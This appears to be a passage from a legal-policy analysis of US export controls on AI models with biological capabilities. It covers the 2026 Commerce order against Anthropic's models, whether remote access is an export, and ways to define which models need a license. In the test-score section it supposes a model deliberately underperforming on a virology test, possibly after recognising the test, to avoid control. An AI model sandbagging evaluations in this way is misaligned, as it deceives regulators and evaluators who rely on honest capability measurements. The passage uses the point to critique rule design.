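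Section 4817(b)(1) authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. These controls are not limited to military intelligence or particular countries, so the provision suits a worldwide order better. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as such a technology. Commerce might answer that an interim control would be little use if it had to wait for public comment. That seems fair for an order that lasted 18 days, but it would be much less convincing for one that lasted a year.

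Even if both authorities apply, BIS still has to identify an item that is subject to the EAR and a transfer of that item. This requirement also applies to is-informed letters, including any sent over the risk of biological weapons.

### Weights, answers or access

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things that Commerce might have meant to control: the model weights, the dangerous answers the model can give, and any use of the running model.

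He thinks the weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers and never gives them to customers. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom it may need to repair its safeguards.

The position is reversed for an open-weight biological model. A foreign user who downloads the smallest version of ESM3 receives the weights, so the transfer is obvious. But if the developer has posted them for anyone to download without restriction, the exclusion for published material probably puts them outside the EAR. Treating weights as the controlled item would therefore work best for a closed model whose weights somebody wants to send abroad, for example to a data center run by a foreign partner.

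The Law Reform Institute argues that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR arguably cover such answers, but whether that justifies cutting off all foreign users depends on how well Anthropic's filters work. If the filters catch nearly all of them, a total ban is hard to defend. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Commerce did not rely on the argument about answers. The June 12 letter names the two models as the items that need a license and does not mention individual answers.

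The remaining candidate is access to the running model, which both letters seem to be about. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so if the weights were the controlled item, Commerce would have listed one item under two names. On June 26 it would have released that item to the approved organizations under one name while still restricting it under the other. The letters make more sense if the controlled item is the whole service, including its safeguards.

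According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces this wording to at least 1996, when no one could have had systems like Claude in mind.

If the service is the controlled item, the developer can change it without changing the weights. Fable 5 became available again after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and the company reports no change to the underlying model. A biological evaluation of the model without safeguards would therefore not describe the controlled item. BIS would have to test the service as customers receive it, and perhaps retest it whenever the developer changed a filter. Controlling the weights would avoid the repeated testing, but it would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although only one of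 them refuses dangerous requests.

### Whether a reply releases the model

Suppose a French biologist in Chicago asks Fable 5 a question and reads the reply. This is a deemed export of the model only if Anthropic "released" technology or source code to her. If she were in Lyon, Commerce could instead argue that Anthropic had sent the model abroad, but only the reply would have left the United States.

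The Harvard Law Review essay argues that neither event is an export of the model. The biologist never sees its weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A subscription gives her, at most, potential access to the model's outputs. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and remote access to software supports the same conclusion.

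The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A competitor who asks Fable 5 enough questions could build a model with some of the same abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way, so it would have trouble arguing that a model's answers reveal nothing.

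The essay answers with an analogy to software. Computers run object code, which people generally cannot read, but a determined engineer can sometimes recover the readable source code from it. Even so, the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's reply one. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code is still an export.

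Distillation also depends on the number of replies collected. If a competitor needed 10 million replies to make a useful copy, an ordinary subscriber asking 50 questions a day would take almost 550 years to collect them, while an organized group with 5,000 such accounts would take 40 days. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that distillation is a good reason to control mass extraction but a poor reason to require a license for one biologist. A copy trained on Fable's replies might also lack much of the dangerous biology, because Fable's safeguards would have blocked many of the relevant answers.

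Commerce could make a more cautious argument, that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop controlled information from getting out. Rozenshtein expects Commerce to rely on something like this, since a total ban would need a precautionary justification. But section 744.22(b) is about the risk that an exported item will end up in the wrong hands. It is much less clear that BIS can use it on the grounds that an export might happen. The objection about potential access applies here too.

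The published exclusion creates a further problem for Commerce. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a plausible way out for Anthropic. The company had not published its weights or code, but if a reply releases the model, then Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the general public since June 9, which looks much like publication. Commerce could answer that Fable's blocked requests are a restriction. It would still have to maintain that a reply reveals enough to count as a release but not enough to count as publication. Mythos 5 does not raise this problem because only a few partners ever had access to it.

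Rozenshtein is less critical of the government than the essay is. He finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. He published on June 15, before the text of the order was public. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and the essay draws on that text to criticize the cited authorities. The essay is more convincing about release, at least under the definitions BIS had adopted by then. The government's position is strongest where a foreign person receives the weights, but most of Anthropic's users were not receiving them.

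The essay also considers whether the Treasury could have restricted access under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the Treasury would not have to show that anyone had released technology. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which might well include a chatbot's replies. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

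### Checking who uses a hosted model

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that a cloud service has none. Users can hide their location with commercial software, and an American subscriber can forward the model's answers to anybody. This is a good objection to licensing a product like Fable 5 by nationality at a few hours' notice. But it goes too far as a general claim, because Anthropic vets the organizations that use Mythos 5, and the June 26 exemption relied on a list of named recipients.

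Even with a list, the company that holds the account may not be the only user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that businesses often build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may be using a restricted model without knowing it. Some systems also switch automatically to the newest model. A drug company might therefore need to know which of its research tools send requests to the model and what citizenship each user of those tools holds.

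This is probably manageable for a hospital or university that already handles controlled pathogens and screens its staff, but it would be much harder for the general public. If a government wanted to license access to a model because of its biological capabilities, the Mythos arrangement would be a more realistic example than the order against Fable 5.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to vacate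 the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction.

Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Legion then dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. Diana Shutzer, a Spencer Fane lawyer speaking for Legion, said that any company building on American AI still faces the threat of a sudden shutdown. No court had decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so the dismissal left that question open.

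A future order could end the same way. The government can withdraw a letter before a judge rules, and a developer may prefer to negotiate with the department that can restore its product. Developers and their customers may therefore have to follow Commerce's reading of "release" without knowing whether a court would accept it.

### Remote access to chips after November 2026

The interim final rule that BIS issued on November 15, 2026, controls remote access differently. It takes effect on the day BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, which BIS had not done when WilmerHale described the rule on November 18. Under the rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign country if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under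 a US arms embargo. WilmerHale gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across the chips those companies use. The firm considers this low because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a license.

BIS does this by treating a change from a permitted to a prohibited use of the hardware as a transfer within the foreign country, without redefining "release". Suppose a data center in Norway rents its chips to local firms and then takes on a large customer headquartered in Shanghai. Under the rule, the operator has made a transfer that needs authorization, even though the chips stay in the same racks. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and data centers run by US companies are not exempt.

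BIS has thus accepted that remote use can require a license even when the user receives no commodity, software or technology. That supports requiring licenses for access to models, but the reasoning is hard to extend to them. The Norwegian operator has an exported item, and BIS controls what happens to it after export. When Anthropic answers a French user from a server in Virginia, nobody has exported the server or the weights, so there is no exported item whose use could change. The rule also does not settle whether the answer releases technology.

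BIS might be able to use the same argument when a developer stores its weights at a foreign data center. If giving new remote users access can count as a transfer of the chips, it could perhaps also count as a transfer of the weights. This would be new, and without a list entry for weights, BIS would have to act through an is-informed letter or a catch-all control.

The rule may still affect access to models indirectly. WilmerHale notes that the license requirement can apply if the exporter knows that a data center's customer, though itself permitted, will use the chips to train models for a company in a restricted country or to provide models to one. For example, if a Norwegian company used a large data center in Norway to offer a protein-design model to a drug company in Shanghai, the chips could require a license even if the model were harmless. If the same developer ran a far more dangerous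 model from Virginia for the same customer, the new requirement would not apply, because the chips would never have left the United States.

Small biological models could also escape the rule abroad, because some need so little computing power that a data center could serve them without coming near the threshold. However, BIS adds up all the computing power the restricted companies use there and at any linked data centers. The rule's one notable exception is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products for online shoppers. It does not cover systems that generate new content, so chatbots and protein-design tools would both be excluded, again without any assessment of what they can do.

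### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority by amending ECRA to let the agency regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, five months before the order against Anthropic, but WilmerHale reported on November 18 that it had not become law. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

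Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used in June, since Congress would have had no reason to grant a power Commerce already had. Rozenshtein similarly thinks the House acted because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to online software. WilmerHale says BIS had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, before issuing the November rule without that authority.

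This is useful evidence of what officials and legislators believed, but an unpassed bill does not establish what existing law means. Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. It also seems to have accepted BIS's practice of treating deemed exports as exports, and the government could argue that covering remote access is a similar extension. That argument is weaker than the one for deemed exports because BIS told companies for years that remote access was not an export.

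If the bill passed, BIS could require a license for remote access to an item subject to the EAR, so it would no longer have to show that each reply releases technology. It would still have to establish that the model is subject to the EAR, and it would need a way to tell exporters which models require a license because of their biological capabilities.

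## Three ways to write the criterion: computing power, described function and test score

A license requirement for biologically dangerous models could set a limit on the computing power used in training, describe something the model can do, or name a test and a pass mark. The differences are easiest to see by trying each option on the same three models:

- Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's language model, whose weights stay on the company's servers;
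- ESM3-large, the largest version of the protein model ESM3, which is on the market in the EU;
- RoseTTAFold, a small open-source model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

A good criterion would cover Mythos 5, since Anthropic itself found that the model met its lower biological threshold. It would probably also cover ESM3-large, if Qureshi and colleagues are right that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in an attack easier. It could reasonably exclude RoseTTAFold, since nobody seems to have shown that the model gives meaningful help with a weapon. But a criterion that excluded RoseTTAFold only because it is small would also exclude a dangerous model of the same size.

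### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS made it the criterion in ECCN 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* quotes the entry as covering "'parameters' for an AI model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'", where "parameters" means the model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the count included any fine-tuning as well as the original training.

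A criterion based on computing power is attractive because a developer can apply it early and cheaply. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, and afterward has an exact record. A government can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. Nobody has to ask the model a dangerous question, and the figure is the same whoever uses the model.

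Mythos 5 probably exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, although developers of leading language models rarely publish the figure. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, puts the training of ESM3-large at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

RoseTTAFold is much smaller again. Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, report that it took four weeks to train on eight V100 chips, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. GPT-4 reportedly cost about $63 million. A V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion operations per second, which gives an upper limit for the whole run:

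8 chips × 2.42 million seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.

That is about 1/40,000 of the threshold in 4E091, and the true figure must be lower because chips never run at full speed for a month.

The threshold therefore had little to do with a model's biological capabilities, even though biological weapons were part of the reason for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists chemical and biological weapons first among the dangers that more capable models could bring. Yet a closed model trained only on films with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could have needed a license, while a protein model trained with 10²⁵ would not have.

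A computing-power threshold can miss a model trained for virology even if it counts fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses 10²³ more to train it on virology. The total rises by about 0.1% and stays below the threshold of 10²⁶, even though the extra training might provide most of the model's ability in a virology laboratory. Developers also learn to achieve the same ability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models over time. BIS seems to have expected to revise the number, since it said the controls would "initially" apply at 10²⁶.

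The rule let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights without a license, except to countries under a US arms embargo. Anthropic could therefore have put Mythos 5 in its own data center in many foreign countries.

BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how any of this would work in practice. The rule took effect when BIS published it in January 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, 22 months after the rule was published.

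The rule's removal is weak evidence about whether training compute is a good criterion. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies about the rule's overall impact, much of which came from its worldwide limits on chips. The replacement rule still relies on computing power, but it measures how fast chips can compute instead of how much computation went into training a model. Its limit for data centers that serve Chinese and certain other companies is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

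A rough calculation shows how far apart the two measures are. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit training, 12 million units come to 750,000 trillion operations per second. If a training run uses 40% of that, it would take:

- about 39 days to reach the 10²⁴ operations behind ESM3-large;
- more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

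The new limit is therefore a serious obstacle to a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier language model remotely. It would barely slow one that wanted to train a large protein model, although other chip controls might still apply.

### Lower thresholds for biological models

The obvious fix is a lower computing threshold for biological models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the government, but the order did not require an export license. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

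ESM3-large used ten times the order's threshold of 10²³ operations, while RoseTTAFold falls short of it by a factor of at least 40. Moulange and colleagues give a far larger gap for RoseTTAFold, but they compare its number of parameters with the order's number of operations. Mythos 5 learned mainly from ordinary text and code, so the order's higher threshold would have applied to it.

A thousandfold difference in the threshold then depends on the word "mainly". A developer that trained a model on 45% DNA and protein sequences and 55% scientific papers could argue that the higher threshold applied, even though that mixture might be more useful to an attacker than either part alone. But the developer can check the proportion in its own records, and an inspector can ask to see them.

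To catch models as small as RoseTTAFold, the government might have to lower the threshold another hundredfold or more. A university group with $10,000 would then have to count its operations, and most of the models above the line would be harmless. Moulange and colleagues conclude that controls on computing power are impractical for many biological tools. They add that academic laboratories and start-ups around the world develop these tools, so an agency would have far more developers to find and check than with frontier language models.

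Specialized models can still be worrying. Moulange and colleagues cite a chemistry case in which researchers combined a model that generates molecules with one that predicts toxicity. Together, the models rediscovered known nerve agents and suggested new compounds that the models predicted to be just as toxic. Although these were predictions rather than weapons, the models' purpose and the way researchers combined them caused concern, and a count of operations measures neither.

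The European Union also uses a threshold of 10²³ operations, but with nearly the opposite result. The AI Act doesn't govern export licenses, but its term "general-purpose" model raises the same drafting problem. According to Hopkins, the EU guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it exceeds 10²³ operations and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Mythos 5 meets both conditions. ESM3-large exceeds the compute threshold but produces proteins, so it doesn't count as general-purpose on the ordinary reading.

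The Act requires safety evaluations only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a model that is not general-purpose is exempt, however dangerous its biological capabilities. As Hopkins notes, the Act's criteria for systemic risk include work with biological sequences, so the guidelines seem to exclude models that the legislators had in mind.

Hopkins suggests two ways for the EU's AI Office to close the gap. It could declare that protein and DNA sequences are languages, or use an exception in the guidelines for models that show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. She argues that ESM3-large qualifies for this exception because it reasons about the sequence, structure and function of proteins.

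The second way, the exception, looks better because it at least depends on what a model can do. Biologists and chip companies speak of the language of proteins, but a definition that relied on that comparison might also cover models of music or chemical formulas. The exception's weakness is that the AI Office would have to decide case by case, so a developer could not be sure of the answer in advance. It also seems poorly suited to narrow tools such as RoseTTAFold, even though, as Hopkins observes, narrow tools can do much more when one uses another's output.

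### A described function

Export law often controls software by what it does. BIS did this for biology in October 2021, when it added ECCN 2D352 for software that works with machines that make DNA. The final rule in the Federal Register (2021) covers only software that is both "designed for" nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers already on the control list and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

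One commenter objected to the second condition because "capable of" ignores a product's purpose. The entry might then cover a product that its makers never meant for the controlled task, even if the ability had nothing to do with the product's main use. The commenter added that an exporter might not know about the ability.

BIS kept the wording. It replied that a control covering only software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would be "far too narrow", and that someone could exploit the uncovered software for biological weapons. That seems right, because hardly any legitimate company designs a product to make pathogens from scratch, so a rule that depended on that purpose would catch almost nobody except people already breaking other laws.

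BIS rejected one particular use of "designed for". It used the same words in the first condition to connect the software to listed equipment. This answers much of the commenter's objection, because a company that writes software for a listed DNA synthesizer knows what the machine is for and can look up its status. BIS expected the entry to produce only about 15 extra license applications.

The entry is also a rare example of BIS acting on an argument about uplift. Another commenter warned that the software would "lower the bar" for obtaining controlled genetic elements and that automated devices might let unskilled people make dangerous DNA sequences. BIS agreed that this supported the control. It relied on what the software could do when connected to a known machine, and did not ask for a trial with novices, which nobody had run.

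None of the three models meets the first condition, because nobody designed them for a listed synthesizer. If BIS deleted that condition to reach AI models, control would depend entirely on the phrase "capable of". A language model can write code for laboratory equipment, as in SecureBio's robot test, but it is unclear whether that makes the model itself capable of "building" a genetic element. The commenter's worry about exporters who do not know what their product can do would also be much more serious, since developers regularly discover abilities in a general model after training it.

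Moulange and colleagues note that US policy on risky research describes experiments of concern without mentioning any technology. A clause for AI models could borrow this approach. One category in the policy covers work that changes which hosts a pathogen can infect, so an export entry might cover "AI models capable of designing changes to a listed virus that alter its host range". This wording is closer to the danger than a threshold on training operations, and it would not go out of date when training became more efficient.

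The clause would be very hard to check. Mythos 5 could presumably suggest such changes if its safeguards were off, but that would be evidence of capability only if the suggestions worked. The only conclusive test would be to make the altered virus, which the control is supposed to prevent. Experts could judge the suggestions on paper instead, but they might disagree. The clause would also need to specify a success rate, because otherwise even a random sequence generator, or a model that gives one good answer in 10,000, is "capable" in some sense.

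Further training also complicates the "capable of" clause. RoseTTAFold predicts the shapes of proteins but does not design them, so it would probably fall outside the clause. Researchers later fine-tuned it to create RFdiffusion, which does design proteins. If "capable of" includes whatever a skilled group could train a model to do, many ordinary scientific models might be covered. If it covers only the model as delivered, someone could export the base model and let the customer fine-tune it.

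BIS could restore some certainty by tying the criterion to something new that a developer can look up. The executive order did this by referring to biological sequence data, somewhat as 2D352 does by referring to listed synthesizers. An entry could cover models of any size that a developer trained specifically on data about listed viruses and that predict or design changes to those viruses. That would suit many specialized tools but not Mythos 5, which learned virology as part of its general training.

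The 2021 rule helps BIS on one legal point. A commenter argued that ECRA's emerging-technology section covers only "technology" and so excludes software. BIS answered that the term, as used there, also includes commodities and software. Commerce relied on the same section for its June 2026 order against Anthropic. If BIS's reading is right, the section could cover a model whether the law treats it as technology or as software.

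### A test score

A test score has the advantage that it measures something close to biological skill and produces a number. An invented clause might read:

> An exporter needs a license for an AI model that correctly answers at least 25% of the 107 text-only questions in the 2025 edition of the Virology Capabilities Test. A BIS-approved laboratory must run the test ten times, with the model's safeguards removed and without internet access, and use the average score.

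The pass mark is slightly above the 22.2% that experts scored in Zhang and colleagues' study. The other details are meant to prevent disputes. Without a fixed number of runs, for example, a developer could repeat the test until the model scored below the pass mark.

Mythos 5 would very probably exceed 25%, since the leading model in the original 2025 study already outperformed most expert virologists. ESM3-large and RoseTTAFold could not answer any of the questions, because they work with proteins and do not process English text. BIS would need another test for ESM3-large and probably a third for RoseTTAFold, because designing a protein and predicting its shape are different tasks. A test on dangerous viruses would also need an answer key, which might itself be hazardous.

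Even for language models, the clause would soon stop being useful, because nearly every new general-purpose model would score above 25%. BIS would want to catch them all if 25% marked the point at which a model becomes dangerous, but the figure only reflects what some experts scored under a time limit, and nobody has connected it to success in a laboratory. BIS might reasonably want to raise the pass mark, but once the leading models answered almost every question correctly, no pass mark could separate them.

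Leaked questions would distort the score sooner. Suppose a model can answer 18% of such questions without having seen them, but 20 of the 107 are in its training data with their answers. It gets those 20 right and 18% of the other 87, or about 16, for a total of 36. Its score is about 33%, so its developer needs a license, even though the model gained only 20 answers from the leak.

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but here a low score would help them avoid export controls. A dishonest developer with leaked questions could therefore train its model to get them wrong. BIS could keep the questions secret, but exporters would then be unable to check their own models. Also, an agency that makes an outside document part of a US regulation generally has to ensure that people affected by the regulation can obtain the document.

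A developer can lower a model's score without knowing the exact questions. If a model could answer 30% but deliberately got a quarter of those wrong, it would score 22.5% and fall outside the clause. A model that recognizes a test might do this without its developer's knowledge. A laboratory could compare the result with scores on similar questions elsewhere and investigate a suspicious gap, but it would need a second test, and the clause would have to specify which result counts.

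Updates to a model can change its score. Suppose a model scores 24% in March and its developer starts exporting it, then improves it in April so that it would score 27%. If every change requires a new test, a company that updates its model each week will always be waiting for the laboratory. If only substantial changes require one, somebody has to define "substantial" without knowing the new score. The test changes too, and when a new edition corrects a faulty question, the clause still refers to the 2025 edition, error included, until BIS amends the regulation.

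With only 107 questions, such an error could determine whether a company has to apply for a license. A model needs 27 correct answers to pass 25%, and 26 give it 24.3%, so one disputed question could change the result.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a much easier task when it controlled laboratory instruments in January 2025 than it would with AI models. Its *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) describes new license requirements for two kinds of instrument. One kind is high-parameter and spectral flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure several features of individual cells at once. A manufacturer can count those features from the design, and the count does not depend on the customer's skill or on whether the machine is being inspected.

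The other kind consists of certain mass spectrometers "specially designed for proteomics", the large-scale study of proteins. BIS defined these by their purpose, as it did the synthesizers in 2D352. Defining an instrument this way is easier than defining a language model this way, because the instrument's manufacturer chooses its parts for a particular job and advertises it for that job.

BIS justified these controls partly on the grounds that the instruments quickly produce large biological datasets that can be used for AI. It was concerned that combining biotechnology with AI and biological design tools could strengthen the militaries of certain countries. It announced the instrument controls two days after the 10²⁶ threshold for model weights. In one week, it had controlled the weights of very large general models and some machines that supply data for biological models, but not the biological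 models themselves.

The wordings sort the three models as follows.

| Criterion | Mythos 5 | ESM3-large | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations, as in ECCN 4E091 | Probably caught | Missed | Missed |
| More than 10²³ operations, mainly on biological sequences | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| More than 10²³ operations and able to generate language, as in the EU | Caught | Missed on the ordinary reading | Missed |
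| Designed for listed synthesizers, as in ECCN 2D352 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Capable of designing changes to a virus's host range | Disputable | Disputable | Probably missed |
| At least 25% on the virology test | Very probably caught | Cannot take the test | Cannot take the test |

### Combining the criteria

Each wording fails in its own way, so a drafter could use more than one, as ECCN 4E091 did. It set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the most advanced open ones. The second exemption was sensible, because requiring a license to export a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

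However, an exporter who wanted to use the exemption would have had to show which model was more powerful. Training compute is a poor guide to that, so the dispute would soon have been about test scores. A comparison of general ability could also give the wrong answer for biology. An open model might be better than a closed one at mathematics and programming but far worse at virology. The closed model could then escape control because the open model was better at tasks unrelated to the danger.

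Another combination would use computing power to screen models and a biological test to make the decision. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 50 models, including 12 of the dangerous ones. The test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A broader screen might also select models trained on data about listed viruses, adding 30 models, 6 of them dangerous.

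| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 0 | 12 | 38 | 8 |
| Test for every model | 1,000 | 18 | 98 | 2 |
| Compute screen, then test | 50 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Compute or training-data screen, then test | 80 | 16 | 6 | 4 |

Adding a test to the compute threshold removes most of the harmless models. Testing only the models above the threshold also reduces the number of tests from 1,000 to 50, which matters if each one requires specialists and several weeks. But this approach misses dangerous models below the threshold, and the imperfect test misses one more. Adding a second criterion for selecting models to test would recover more of the missed models than improving the test, because even a perfect test would catch only 12 dangerous models if they were selected by compute alone.

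The screen might be 10²⁶ operations for any model, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Of the three real models, Mythos 5 would probably go to a test for language models and ESM3-large to one for protein models. RoseTTAFold would go to neither test unless it met the training-data condition, and that seems about right given what is publicly known about it.

The screen also improves the timing, because a developer can tell before training starts that a model will need a test, and can book the laboratory and plan the release around the result. An update that adds little computing power would be harder to handle, as with the general model given extra training in virology. A rule could address this by requiring a new test whenever a developer fine-tunes a screened model on specified kinds of biological data, whatever the amount.

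The drafters would still have to decide how to treat an untested model above the screen. If it needs no license until it fails the test, its developer has an incentive to delay testing. BIS could instead presume that the model is controlled and let the developer prove otherwise, as it already does in a similar way with some chips. Morrison Foerster explains that when a manufacturer handles certain advanced logic chips for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorized, BIS presumes that the chips fall under a controlled entry. The manufacturer can overcome the presumption only in specified ways, which BIS reduced in November 2026.

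A presumption would probably work for Anthropic, which tests its leading models before release anyway. It could work badly for a university laboratory that has trained a protein model the size of ESM3-large and cannot pay for an approved test. The laboratory could easily avoid the presumption by publishing the model's weights, because the published exclusion probably covers weights that anyone may download. The rule could therefore encourage developers to publish dangerous models that it was meant to keep from some foreign users.

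## Who receives the uplift and who needs a license

Even a criterion that selected the right models would not settle who may use them, because uplift studies and export licenses classify people differently. Most trials measure how much a model helps novices. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so undergraduates and other beginners stand in for any small group that lacks the skills to make a weapon. Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, also concerns people with basic technical training, who could live in any country. Export law classifies recipients by country, nationality and known end use, so an American who asks a chatbot about viruses while in the United States does not receive an export.

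| User | What the uplift evidence shows | What US export law requires |
|---|---|---|
| American novice at home | In 2026 studies, models greatly improved novices' written answers but had no clear effect on completing the core laboratory tasks | No license |
| Foreign student in the United States | Nothing specific to nationality; the novice results apply if she is a beginner | A license for some unpublished technology on listed agents, depending on her citizenship; usually none for general laboratory help |
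| Laboratory in an allied country | Experts using Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to save time, but the exercise had no comparison group | Usually no EAR license for technology on listed agents; State Department authorization for data on militarized agents |
| State weapons program | No trial with a comparable team; developers rely on expert judgment | A license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows of the weapons use, with refusal if the item would contribute materially |

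The evidence on uplift is best for American novices, who need no license, and most limited for state programs, which export law treats most strictly. If the government required licenses for a model because it helped novices, the requirement would keep the model from many foreign novices, but American novices could still use it and get the same help.

A reasonable argument for doing this anyway is that the police can search an American suspect's home and arrest him, whereas a license may be one of the few ways to influence a stranger abroad. But that argument depends on what governments can do about dangerous people, which an uplift trial doesn't measure.

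Results for novices are also weak evidence of how much a model would help a state program. The program's trained scientists might gain most from help with a difficult design problem, which a trial with beginners would probably leave out because none of them could attempt it.

### Controls based on purpose

The catch-all controls on biological weapons in sections 744.4 and 744.6 of the EAR fit the uplift evidence better than the rest of export law because they apply to weapons work in every country.

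Section 744.4, BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, requires exporters to get a license for any item subject to the EAR if they "know that the item will be used" to design, develop, produce or stockpile a biological weapon. The item could be a fermenter or an unlisted piece of software. No license exceptions apply, and BIS refuses the license if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon.

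Under section 744.6, a US person needs a license to "support" biological weapons work anywhere in the world, according to the August 2026 text in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. Support includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" that work. BIS defines "US person" for this purpose to include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. A foreign student in Boston is therefore a US person if she helps someone abroad with a biological weapon, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled technology.

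BIS (2005) made both controls worldwide, so they apply to a weapons project in Canada as well as one in North Korea. When BIS reviews an application under section 744.4, it still considers the importing country's nonproliferation record, along with the specific end use, the importance of the export to the weapon and any assurances against misuse.

Section 744.6 is particularly relevant to hosted models because it covers services. Section 744.4 requires an export, reexport or transfer of an item, and whether a chatbot's reply exports the model is unsettled. But a US developer that knowingly ran its model for a foreign weapons program would be performing a service, so section 744.6 could apply regardless of how a court defined an export.

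As CSET explains, the section controls the US person's activity, so it also covers help given with uncontrolled tools. An American consultant who used a freely downloadable protein model to help a foreign weapons program would need a license, even if the exclusion for published material put the model outside the EAR.

If the State Department already requires authorization for the help, its rules apply instead of section 744.6. Those rules, the ITAR, forbid US persons from helping a foreign person develop a listed military item without authorization. CSET notes that the ban applies even if the AI system they use is not itself export-controlled.

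It is less clear whether the export rules cover a novice in the United States. Section 744.6 refers to weapons work "in or by any country", which could in theory include the United States. However, according to CSET, the export rules do not or could not reach activities that take place entirely within the country and involve no foreign person. Making a biological weapon is still a serious crime, but under other US laws rather than the export license rules.

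BIS can also require a license before an exporter knows of any weapons use. It can send an is-informed letter under section 744.4 if there is an "unacceptable risk" of such use, but under section 744.6 it can act if a US person's activity "could involve" support for weapons work. CSET explains that BIS used section 744.6 in October 2022 to restrict US persons' support for advanced chip production in China.

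BIS could perhaps use the same power to require a license before US companies give certain foreign institutes access to an advanced biology model. The rule could describe the customer instead of the model, so BIS would not have to set a computing threshold or choose a virology test. CSET similarly suggests that officials could control support to foreign military, security and intelligence services when they can't define clear technical thresholds for AI systems. Congress broadened BIS's authority over such support in December 2022. But officials would need to know which customers to worry about.

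### Whether an uplift finding counts as knowledge

A developer might report in a system card that its model can significantly help people with basic training make a biological weapon. Section 744.4 would apply to exports of the model if that report meant the developer "knows" somebody will use the model to make such a weapon.

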